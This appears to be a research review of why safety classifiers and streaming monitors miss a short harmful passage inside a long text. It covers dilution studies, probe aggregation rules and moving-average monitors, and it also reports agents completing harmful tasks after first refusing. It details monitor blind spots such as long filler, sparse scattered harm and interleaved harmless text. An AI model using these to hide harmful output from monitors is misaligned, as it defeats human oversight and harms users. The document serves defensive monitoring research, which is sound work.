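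One result from the 2026 study does involve harm that the model wrote itself. When the model could backtrack anywhere, 1% of its responses to ordinary harmful requests were harmful. This rose to 7% when the researchers blocked backtracking in the middle of responses, and to 18% when they blocked it entirely. So some harm emerged partway through, and the model usually removed it. However, the study got this result with openly harmful requests rather than long innocent ones.

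Some newer training methods come closer to teaching a model to stop itself late in a response. *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, cuts an unsafe response just before the first clearly risky token, then adds a short statement such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The model thus learns to stop just before the harm instead of after it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to recover from their own unsafe reasoning instead of from harmful passages that someone else has written. However, this recovery happens before the answer, not late in it.

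### Refusals in long contexts

Each token a model writes becomes part of its context, so a very long response might weaken refusals through length alone, but the available evidence is about long inputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to the input. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the abstract but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the input neared the model's maximum length.

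These shifts are hard to interpret as changes in safety. Grok also failed at every harmless task at 200,000 tokens, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Most of the large changes appeared at tens of thousands of tokens, well beyond the length of an ordinary response. A small share of refusals came only after the model had begun the task, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool.

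*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that refused a harmful request completed it later in the same run. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. However, the pressure on these agents continued after they refused, whereas a model writing one long response receives no new request before the harmful passage.

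## Why classifiers miss a short harmful passage in a long text

Developers train and test most safety classifiers on short texts, and many of these classifiers miss a harmful passage once enough harmless text surrounds it. The most detailed evidence comes from the LongGuard study (Chen et al., August 2026), which measured how far recall falls as a text grows and then examined the classifiers' internals to find the cause.

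### The benchmark

The researchers drew about 15,200 short prompts and responses, some harmful and some safe, from 17 existing safety benchmarks. They padded each one with neutral filler to one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed it at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the filler. For example, a 100-word passage placed three quarters of the way through the filler in a 4,096-word text has 2,997 words of filler before it and 999 after.

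The filler came from English Wikipedia. An article about a poison could set off a classifier by itself, so the researchers ran every chunk of filler through a group of classifiers and discarded any chunk that at least one flagged. They made two versions of each text, one with random filler and one with filler on a related topic. Of the 30,400 texts, 17,600 contained a harmful sample.

The tests covered 13 open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The results have 15 rows because two Qwen3Guard models each appear twice, once in strict mode and once in loose mode. When the sample was a response, the classifier also received the user's prompt.

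### How far recall fell

Average recall on harmful texts across the 15 rows fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. More than half of that drop occurred by 4,096 words, where average recall was 44%. A long AI answer can reach that length, so the problem also affects texts much shorter than a book. The table gives recall on harmful texts for seven of the rows, and its last column gives recall on safe texts (the share of safe texts correctly called safe).

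| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe texts, 256 → 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 67.2% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 84.8% → 95.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 84.6% | 79.8% | 68.7% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% → 95.2% |
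| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 92.1% → 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% → 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.8% → 100.0% |

Performance on short text was a poor predictor of performance on long text. WildGuard scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, OpenAI's open safety classifier, on short text, but it lost 86 points on long text, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15. Writing out reasons for a verdict did not reliably help. GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B, which both do this, lost 44 and 63 points.

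Recall on safe texts rose in 11 of the 15 rows because the classifiers were calling more texts safe, whether or not they were harmful. At 16,384 words, ShieldGemma called every text safe. Recall on safe texts fell in other rows, and the rises and falls partly cancelled out. The average change of only 1.3 points therefore doesn't show that the classifiers still judged safe texts as well as before.

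In the other four rows it fell, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to outputs that broke the required format. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3-8B's were unreadable. The researchers counted each unreadable output as a wrong answer, so some of the harmful texts recorded as missed by these models were formatting failures. An operator could stop the response whenever the classifier's output is unreadable.

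Because of the drift towards "safe", the table overstates how much worse some classifiers became at telling harmful texts from safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall fell from 84.6% to 18.4%, but its false positive rate also fell, from 21.5% to 4.8%. An operator could recover some recall by lowering the threshold for long texts. If the scores of harmful and safe texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept the false positive rate at 21.5% would give a recall of about 49% at 32,768 words. The loss would still be large, at about 36 points instead of 66.

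### Separating dilution from length

Recall might fall because the harmful share of the text shrinks, or because classifiers work worse on any long text. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts that were just as long but consisted entirely of copies of the harmful sample.

Average recall for the 13 models (using strict mode for the Qwen models) fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Length alone therefore seems to account for about 18 of the 51 points lost with filler, and the filler itself for the other 33. The researchers suggest that the 18 points reflect limits on how much text a model can process and difficulty handling positions later in a text than it usually processes.

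The subtraction is only approximate. A text made of copies has harmful material at every position, so the control removes any effect of position along with dilution. A passage repeated a hundred times may also look more alarming than a single copy. Both effects would exaggerate the role of dilution, though they would have to be very large to explain a difference of 33 points.

Recall also fell as the harmful share of the text shrank. The classifiers caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, but 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. However, the smallest shares occurred in the longest texts, so these figures alone cannot separate the effect of share from the effect of length.

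Ghorbanpour and Fraser separated the effect of text length from that of the harmful share by mixing harmful and harmless comments, holding the length fixed, and raising the harmful share from 5% to 50%. The models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences as the share rose, at every length from 600 to 6,000 tokens. In another test, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and both recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) fell.

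Their results also suggest why a classifier might be biased towards calling long text safe. When Llama 3 judged comments one at a time, it labelled 37% of them toxic, although only 11% were. In a long list, it flagged close to the right share but often picked the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have an implicit expectation of how common harm is. If safety classifiers have one too, thousands of neutral words could make them less likely to call the whole text harmful, but neither study tested this.

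### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues traced the failure through three steps in six of the classifiers. The first is attention, the process by which a language model draws on other tokens when it processes a given token. Each of the model's many attention heads scores the available tokens for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The weights at the last token of the input matter most for the verdict, because that is where the classifier computes how strongly to favour "safe" or "unsafe".

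Because the weights must add up to one, every token of filler competes with the harmful passage. Suppose one relevant token has a score of s and each of the other N − 1 tokens has a score of μ. The relevant token's weight is then

1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−(s − μ))).

If the gap s − μ is 6, the relevant token gets 61% of the attention in a text of 256 tokens, but only 1.2% in a text of 32,768. Keeping its weight at 61% in the longer text would require a gap of about 10.9. The gap has to grow with the logarithm of the text length N to keep the weight constant, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

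The problem also occurs outside safety classifiers. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that softmax must spread its weights more thinly as the number of items grows, if the scores stay within fixed bounds. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures in searches of very large document collections to the same effect. One option is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the score gap such a function needs between relevant and irrelevant tokens does not grow with the length of the text, if the number of relevant tokens stays fixed.

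In the six classifiers, the last token's attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, while the share of attention going to the filler rose. In the texts made of copies, attention to harmful material was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

A fall of three to five times is much smaller than the fiftyfold fall in the example above, and specialised heads may partly explain the difference. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received, depending on the model. The heads already ranked similarly in the general-purpose models from which developers had built the classifiers, so safety training seems to have strengthened these heads instead of creating new ones.

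The second step is the margin, the classifier's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". If the classifier could output only those two words, a margin of 2 would mean an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 would mean 27%. The average margin on harmful texts fell in all six classifiers as the amount of filler grew, but it did not fall systematically in the texts made of copies.

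The third step is the verdict, which changes to "safe" when the margin drops below zero. A passage that starts with a large margin can lose much of it and still be flagged, but a small drop is enough for a borderline passage to be missed. Dilution is therefore likely to hide mild or ambiguous harm first.

The three measures also moved together across the 48 combinations of model and length. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain, but not proof of one. The 48 points come from only six models, and the correlations would be similar if some models were simply better than others at all three steps.

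### Changing what the classifier can see

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from two interventions on texts of 8,192 words or more. When they hid everything except the harmful passage and the fixed wording around the input, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the passage and kept an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24.0%. The gain therefore came from keeping the passage while removing the text that competed with it, not from shortening the visible text alone. Because classifiers still labeled some texts harmful without seeing the harmful passage, some of their recall on long texts may not come from detecting it.

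The second intervention kept the text the same and increased the last token's attention to the passage in the 5% of heads that favoured it most consistently. Multiplying this attention by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly.

This supports the view that attention affects the verdict, but an eightfold increase in attention recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered. Dilution may also act through the other heads or at earlier tokens, which the experiment did not change. The proposed chain also does not explain the 18-point fall on texts made of copies, since attention and margins held up on those texts in the six classifiers. Unreadable outputs or length limits may account for that fall. The researchers' main remedy, judging the text in short segments, also fits the dilution account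 because it raises the harmful share within a segment.

### Where the passage stands

The study's appendix reports how recall varied with the harmful passage's position when text length was fixed. In 256-word responses, average recall was only 0.1 points higher at the two ends than at the three middle positions. In 16,384-word responses, the difference was 17.9 points. For prompts, it grew from 6.7 to 30.9 points over the same range of lengths.

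For responses, recall was highest at every length when the harmful passage came first, and about as low when it came at the end as in the middle. Assuming the end had no advantage, a passage at the start of a 16,384-word response had an advantage of about 36 points. Chen and colleagues think that classifiers rely mainly on safety cues at the beginning of a reply. They may have learned to do this because late harm is scarce in training data.

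Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that models generally detected harmful content better at the beginning of a text. They used 1,500-token texts in which a quarter of the content was harmful, and put all the harmful content in the first, middle or last third. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had the highest recall for the first third and the lowest for the last. Mistral did slightly better with the middle than with the beginning on two of the three datasets.

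The studies agree less about harmful content at the end of a text. The end was usually a good position for detection in LongGuard's prompts, but it was the worst position for Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models. Differences between the tasks might explain this. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked for a list of harmful sentences in ascending order, which may favour early ones, while a safety classifier assigns one label to the whole text. Harmful content also made up a much larger share of Ghorbanpour and Fraser's texts than of most of LongGuard's.

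A classifier that judges a finished response therefore misses a harmful passage mainly because the passage is a small share of the text. Position made almost no difference in short responses and mattered only as the filler grew. In longer ones, a late passage is harder to find than one at the start, but it does not seem to be much harder to find than one in the middle.

When a classifier repeatedly judges a growing response, a harmful passage that starts late makes up only a small share of the text at first. A 60-word harmful passage that begins at word 101 makes up 37.5% of the text when it ends (60 of 160 words). If the same passage begins at word 3,001, it makes up about 2% (60 of 3,060 words). If the response then stayed harmful, it would take another 2,940 harmful words for the share to reach half. If it became harmless again, the share would keep falling, so the check made just as the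 passage ends is the best chance to catch it.

### How to read the streaming model's result

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the only streaming monitor in the study, fell from 84.6% to 18.4%, but most of the harmful texts did not test its streaming. About two thirds of them (12,000 of 17,600) were prompts, which the model classifies only once, at the final token. Chen and colleagues also place this model in a group whose losses differed markedly between prompts and responses, so the combined figure may not describe either very well.

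For responses, the result depends on which token's label counts as the verdict. In deployment, a flag at any token can stop the response, and Fang and colleagues scored this monitor the same way. The LongGuard paper does not specify whether it counted a flag at any token or only the label on the last one.

It is easy to read only the last token's label by accident. The sample code on Qwen's model card reads the final label in the results after each call. This works when the program sends the response one token at a time, because each token's label is then the final one in its call. A test that sent the whole response in one call and read only the final label would ignore any earlier flags.

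The two readings measure different abilities. If any token can trigger a flag, a harmful passage at the start of a 32,768-word response should be about as easy to catch as the same passage alone. If only the last token counts, the monitor must still label the text unsafe after more than 30,000 words of Wikipedia. The monitor is trained to do this, but a service that had already stopped the response would not need it.

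The falling false positive rate is weak evidence that the monitor's label was read only at the last token. If any token could trigger a flag, adding filler after a safe sample could create false alarms but not remove them. The evidence is weak because filler before the sample could make the monitor less likely to flag it, and the model classifies prompts at the last token in either case. The 18.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the monitor would catch late harm in a live response. Recording the label at every token of the same texts would show whether the monitor missed the passage or flagged it and later changed its label.

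### How far the results carry over

The fall in recall is not specific to Wikipedia filler. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six classifiers with other kinds of filler, using 50 harmful passages at each length. Between the shortest and longest texts, recall fell by 41 points with real conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

Inserted passages differ from harm that develops within a response. In a real answer, the innocent part is usually about the same subject as the harmful part. The researchers found that recall was 2 to 4 points higher with related filler than with random filler, which suggests slightly smaller losses in practice. But an adversary could use the innocent text to make the harmful passage seem legitimate, for instance by presenting it as part of a safety lesson. Unrelated encyclopedia text does not have this effect. Each inserted sample was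 also a complete prompt or response that the original benchmark had labelled harmful by itself, whereas a passage written as part of a longer answer may need the earlier text to make sense.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's drop from 62.8% at 16,384 words to 33.5% at 32,768 may come partly from exceeding its normal input limit. vLLM's deployment guide, *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, sets the maximum input at 32,768 tokens, and English text usually has more tokens than words. The results up to 4,096 words avoid this problem and are more relevant to AI responses. Over that range, Qwen3Guard-Gen lost 8 points, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 2, LlamaGuard3 lost 40 and WildGuard lost 73.

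## Turning token scores into one verdict

A classifier that labels a whole text combines its evidence inside the network, where an operator has little control over it. For a monitor that scores every token, the designer has to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the token scores into one verdict. This choice largely determines whether a short harmful passage in a long response still affects the verdict.

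### Four rules and one example

Let zᵢ be the monitor's raw score for token i, where zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and let n be the number of tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage scores +4, every other token scores −2, and the monitor flags a response if the combined score is zero or higher. The table gives the combined score for responses of 300 and 2,000 tokens.

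| Rule | Formula | 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ zᵢ | 0 | −1.7 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ exp(aᵢ)zᵢ / Σ exp(aᵢ) | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| Maximum | max zᵢ | +4 | +4 |
| Maximum over rolling windows of w tokens | maxₜ (1/w)(zₜ₋w₊₁ + … + zₜ) | +4 | +4 |

The mean equals −2 + 6s, where s is the harmful share, so it reaches zero only if a third of the text is harmful. The harmful passage makes up exactly a third of the response with 200 innocent tokens, but with 1,900 the mean drops to −1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%. The last row uses windows of 100 tokens. The highest-scoring window contains only the harmful passage, so it averages +4 in both responses.

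An attention-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with a higher relevance aᵢ, a second learned number for each token. The table assumes that harmful tokens score 3 points higher in relevance than the others, so each counts as much as e³, or about 20, innocent tokens. The score then stays above zero until the response reaches about 4,100 tokens, instead of 300. Beyond that, the innocent text outweighs the harmful passage, for the same reason that a classifier's attention to such a passage weakens in long texts. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the relevance gap would have to be about 8.4 to keep the score at zero.

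A maximum suits harm that a few tokens can reveal, but an average sometimes works better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rolling-window rule for activation probes, and in the paper's tests the rule did worse than the mean and the attention-weighted mean. The probes were built to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The researchers suggest that the averages did better because such a judgement often depends on every token.

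### The Gemini probe study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared these rules on very long texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted a low-compute way to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their probes use activations from halfway through the model. Most of the designs pass each token's activations through a small neural network and then through several heads, usually ten, that each score the token.

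The probes were trained on about 3,200 short prompts, including attacks and ordinary traffic. Each design was trained 100 times from different random starting points, and the version that did best on a separate validation set of short prompts was kept. Long prompts were deliberately left out because probes train on stored activations, and those of a long prompt take up a lot of memory.

The long test prompts were close to the largest that Gemini accepts. The researchers surrounded innocent coding requests with related software code, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, the end or just before the last block of code. A request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of such a prompt.

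For each probe, Kramár and colleagues also chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation set, counting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. They used no long texts to make this choice, so the results show how well each rule works when a threshold set on short texts is applied to texts hundreds of times longer.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long innocent prompts |
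|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, read by maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and read by maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean probe missed nearly everything, as expected. In the toy example, 100 harmful tokens would raise the mean of a 900,000-token text by less than 0.001, too little to detect with any threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a mean probe did worse on long prompts, and they replaced it with the maximum of a moving average.

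In the Gemini paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the long innocent prompts but missed 88% of the attacks. These results contradict the paper's text, which describes attention weighting as prone to false alarms on long prompts.

Taking the maximum of an attention-trained probe's token scores, instead of averaging them, removed all the misses. The signal of harm was therefore still present in the activations near the harmful request, even in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, but averaging had hidden it. Chen and colleagues found a different failure in classifiers that give their verdict at the last token, which work only if evidence from the harmful passage is carried forward to the end of the text. A probe that scores the tokens in the passage itself avoids this problem.

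This design raised false alarms on 44% of long innocent prompts, but that figure depends heavily on the threshold. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with missed attacks counting only a fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The same design then raised false alarms on 3.8% of long innocent prompts and missed 2.2% of long attacks, not far from the rolling-window probe's original results. But it now missed 24% of short attacks, compared with 9% for the rolling-window probe at its original threshold. The advantage of the rolling windows is that one threshold worked reasonably well at both lengths.

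Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further study. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. At most 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data. A miss rate of 3.0% is therefore at most 13 prompts, so small differences between the best designs mean little. The probe was much weaker against disguised attacks than long ones, and it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

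Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the length problem, without any change to the attention rule. Presumably the probe learned a larger gap in relevance between harmful and harmless tokens. But the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. That may be acceptable for a single final probe, but it is harder to justify for a team that wants to try hundreds of designs.

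The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers picked two for testing, and both replaced the attention average with a maximum. The final one missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long innocent prompts. This suggests that the maximum was not just the researchers' own preference, although the discovery wasn't fully independent because the search had access to some long prompts when it ranked designs.

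### Why a maximum picks up stray spikes

Innocent tokens sometimes score high by chance, so using the maximum score raises more false alarms as the text grows. Suppose the innocent tokens' scores in the toy example average −2 but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are independent and the threshold is zero, the maximum rule wrongly flags about 6% of innocent 2,000-token texts and practically all innocent 900,000-token texts. Using the mean raises fewer false alarms as the text grows, because random variation cancels out and the mean of an innocent text settles closer to −2.

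Another problem with the Gemini probes is that their maximum rule takes the highest-scoring token separately for each head, then adds up the results. A probe with ten heads can therefore combine ten unrelated spikes from different parts of a prompt. When Kramár and colleagues tried 20 heads, using the maximum rule in both training and scoring, the probe falsely flagged 82% of long innocent prompts. Results for designs of this kind varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figure may be partly bad luck.

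How the probe is trained also matters. In an attention probe, an irrelevant token can have almost any score, because its low weight keeps it from affecting the average. Training therefore does little to correct a high score on such a token, but taking the maximum counts that score in full. This probably explains why false alarms fell from 44.0% to 7.8% when the researchers used the maximum in training too. The training method in *SingProbe Technical Report* addresses the same problem in responses by giving more weight to errors on tokens that the probe rates as risky. In a harmless response, those high scores are errors, so training lowers them.

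Length also affects detectors that monitor AI responses. *TRACE* (2026) compares two streaming detectors, and on one set of test prompts, S-Eval, the longest fifth of the safe responses accounted for most of each detector's false alarms. A detector can therefore have a low overall false positive rate and still cut off many safe answers for users who ask for long ones.

### What carries over from prompts to responses

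Kramár and colleagues monitored prompts, not outputs. They did not test whether any rule could flag a response partway through, and they leave probes trained on outputs to future work. Still, much of what they found follows from arithmetic that applies to any sequence of token scores, whether a user or a model wrote the text. Unlike the maximum score, the mean depends on the share of the text that is harmful.

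A monitor that uses one of the maximum rules flags the same texts whether it runs live or waits for the end, because the highest score so far passes the threshold at some point if and only if the highest score in the finished text is above it. The false positive rate measured on finished responses is therefore also the per-response rate for live monitoring.

This isn't true of averages, which can rise above the threshold and then fall below it again. A live monitor that tracked the running mean would catch a harmful passage at the start of a response, before innocent text diluted it. The 99.1% miss rate describes late harm fairly well, but not this early harm. In the toy example, after 1,900 innocent tokens, it would take 950 harmful tokens to bring the running mean up to zero, and the passage has only 100.

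An attention-weighted average also becomes slower to change as the response gets longer. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can update it with little computation as each token arrives, using the rule A ← A + β(z − A), where A is the average so far, z is the new token's score and β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight of all tokens so far, including the new one. After 1,900 harmless tokens with a weight of 1 each, a harmful token with a weight of 20 has a β of about 1%, so it moves the average only about 1% of the way to its own score. Near the start of the response, the same token could move the average most of the way.

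The effect sizes should not carry over to responses. The average long prompt in the study was 450 times as long as a 2,000-token response, so a response has far less dilution and far fewer chances for a stray spike. Harmful text may also be harder to recognise in a response, because it may be phrased as one more step in an ordinary explanation, whereas the study's long attacks each contained a compact request with a clear aim.

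Some evidence does come from model-written text, though it concerns errors more than harm. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained probes to detect responses containing false statements. Their version of the maximum takes the highest value of each learned feature across all tokens, then combines the features into one score. On long factual answers from three models, it had a higher AUC than the mean in all six comparisons. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false response scores higher than a randomly chosen accurate one. For Mistral-Nemo, the advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when average length rose from 237 to 922 tokens. For the smaller Llama model, it stayed at about one point, but that model's answers averaged only 391 tokens even at the higher length limit.

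Fujikawa and Sato warn that the longer condition also used different prompts and had a different share of false answers, so length may not explain the change. For Mistral-Nemo, only 69 of the longer training responses contained false statements. The results support using the maximum, but they are weak evidence that its advantage grows with length.

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to avoid the mean in training as well as in use. If only s of a response's T tokens carry any signal, each contributes a small fraction of the average, so the correction that training sends back through the average is weak. Fujikawa and Sato prove that, under this assumption, using the maximum instead increases the squared size of the correction by a factor of at least the order of (T/s)². With ten informative tokens out of 1,000, the correction itself would be roughly 100 times as large.

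*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses probes on the written reasoning of AI models to predict whether harm will follow. Probes that read a single token gave unstable scores that barely separated harmful cases from harmless ones. Probes that combined all the tokens so far gave stable scores, and taking the maximum over those tokens separated the two groups most cleanly.

### Choosing the window

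Averaging scores over a rolling window is a compromise between taking their maximum and taking their overall mean. If one harmless token scores +8 among tokens that score −2, the maximum is +8 and the monitor raises a false alarm. A ten-token window containing that spike averages −1, and a 100-token window averages −1.9, so neither triggers an alarm.

The window has to be short enough for the harmful passage to fill a large share of it. In the toy example, a window's score reaches zero when a third of its tokens are harmful. A 15-token harmful passage fills a ten-token window and scores +4, but in a 100-token window it scores only −1.1 and goes undetected. A short window also reduces how much harmful text appears before detection. When a dense harmful passage follows a long innocent opening, a ten-token window reaches zero after four harmful tokens, while a 100-token window takes 34. These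 numbers don't depend on how late the passage starts, as long as the innocent text before it fills the window. Short windows therefore work well for late harm concentrated in one passage.

Even a short window may be too long for some harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues required their English monitor's rule to be able to stop a harmful response of one to three tokens, which rules out window averages and long runs of high scores. Their monitor stops the response if one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two in a row have at least 0.70. They note that this weakness of averages doesn't show up in standard tests, since very few of the harmful responses in them are that short. Averages would have the same weakness with a two-word harmful answer buried in a long response.

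Windows help less when innocent text scores high for a whole sentence. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied exchanges of about 3,000 tokens on biological and chemical weapons. They blamed many false alarms on probes that react to a few technical terms, so they proposed scoring windows of 16 tokens and averaging the eight highest scores instead of taking only the highest. They trained probes with this rule and a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges.

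They measured performance with a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters in practice. On a test with Llama 3.1 where the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, the new probe scored 96.0 and a rolling-window probe of the Gemini type scored 93.4. When the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology, the scores were 68.3 and 19.6. The two probes also differed in other ways, so aggregation can't account for the whole gap. But the results show that a rule can work well when the harmless examples are everyday conversations and fail when they closely resemble harmful text. The long innocent prompts in the Gemini study were ordinary code, which may have made the rolling-window rule look better than it is.

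A single harmful passage of 23 tokens can fill all eight of the averaged windows, because a new window ends at every token and neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely. Averaging therefore requires a somewhat longer harmful passage than taking the maximum over windows, but it should resist dilution nearly as well. He et al. still expect problems with long, innocent technical discussions, which can keep scores high for many windows in a row, and with adversaries who mix in harmless text to interrupt the high scores.

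Windows do badly on sparse harm. Suppose the 100 harmful tokens from the toy example come as 50 pairs, evenly spread over 2,000 tokens. No ten-token window contains more than one pair, so the highest window score is −0.8 and the monitor flags nothing. A longer window doesn't help, because about 5% of its tokens are harmful wherever it falls, which makes its average close to −1.7. A plain maximum would still find a token that scores +4, but two isolated words seldom score that high.

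Longer fragments also go undetected if each is only mildly suspicious, because a maximum over windows gives the same verdict whether a response has one passage that scores −0.5 or forty.

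## Monitors with fading memory and monitors that accumulate evidence

A monitor has to carry evidence forward from one passage to the next if forty mildly suspicious passages are to count for more than a single one. It can keep a running average, in which old evidence fades, or a running sum, in which evidence accumulates.

### The exponential moving average

An exponential moving average keeps a single number, m, and updates it at every token:

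mₜ = (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ + αzₜ

Here zₜ is the raw score of the newest token and α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Expanding mₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₂ and so on with the same formula shows how much each earlier token still counts. The newest token has a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), and a token k steps back α(1 − α)ᵏ. The half-life is the number of steps after which a token's weight has halved. Setting (1 − α)ᵏ to 1/2 gives k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α).

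Cunningham and colleagues use this average in the probes that guard Claude. They trained the probes on windows of 16 tokens but switched to a moving average for live use because it stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The usual way to match a moving average to a window of M tokens is to set α = 2/(M + 1), which makes the average age of the evidence the same in both. For 16 tokens, α is 2/17, or about 0.118, and the half-life is about 5.5 tokens. A token 100 steps back has less than a millionth of the total weight.

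The two averages still behave a little differently. In the earlier toy example, harmful tokens score +4, innocent tokens score −2, and the monitor flags a response when the combined score reaches zero. After a long innocent opening, the moving average m is −2, and n harmful tokens later it is 4 − 6(1 − α)ⁿ. It passes zero at the fourth harmful token, while the average over a 16-token window does so at the sixth, and a longer opening changes neither number. The moving average reacts sooner because it gives the newest token nearly twice the weight. For the same reason, a single innocent token scoring +15 can trigger it, whereas the window would require a score of +30. A threshold chosen for one should therefore not be reused for the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating their probes with the moving average.

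### Monitors that learn how fast to forget

A recurrent monitor keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates all of them at each token. *Kelp* describes one that reads the writing model's activations. Leaving out a very small correction, the update for each number in the state is

new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × candidate

The candidate is a new estimate based on the current token and part of the old state. The weight g, called the update gate, works like α, except that the monitor recomputes it at each token. The half-life is 69 tokens if g stays at 0.01 and one token if it stays at 0.5. *Kelp* calls the design an "adaptive leaky integrator", with a gate meant to open when a token carries strong evidence and stay nearly closed when the text is harmless or ambiguous.

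ADTGuard, the monitor that checks each token before release, uses a state-space model. Each number in its state follows

sₜ = exp(ΔₜA)sₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

where xₜ is the input from the current token, Bₜ controls how that input enters the state, and A is a learned negative number. The step size Δₜ varies with the text. If A is −0.1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 99% of the old value, and a step size of 5 keeps only 61%. ADTGuard reads several layers of the writing model at each token, and what it finds there adjusts the step size.

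The fixed average must write every token into memory with the same weight. A learned gate could avoid this weakness by staying almost closed during harmless padding, so that the padding does not dilute or replace earlier evidence. But to keep half of a stored value across 1,000 tokens, the gate value g must average less than 0.0007. A monitor is unlikely to learn gates that small unless its training data includes responses where evidence that far apart matters.

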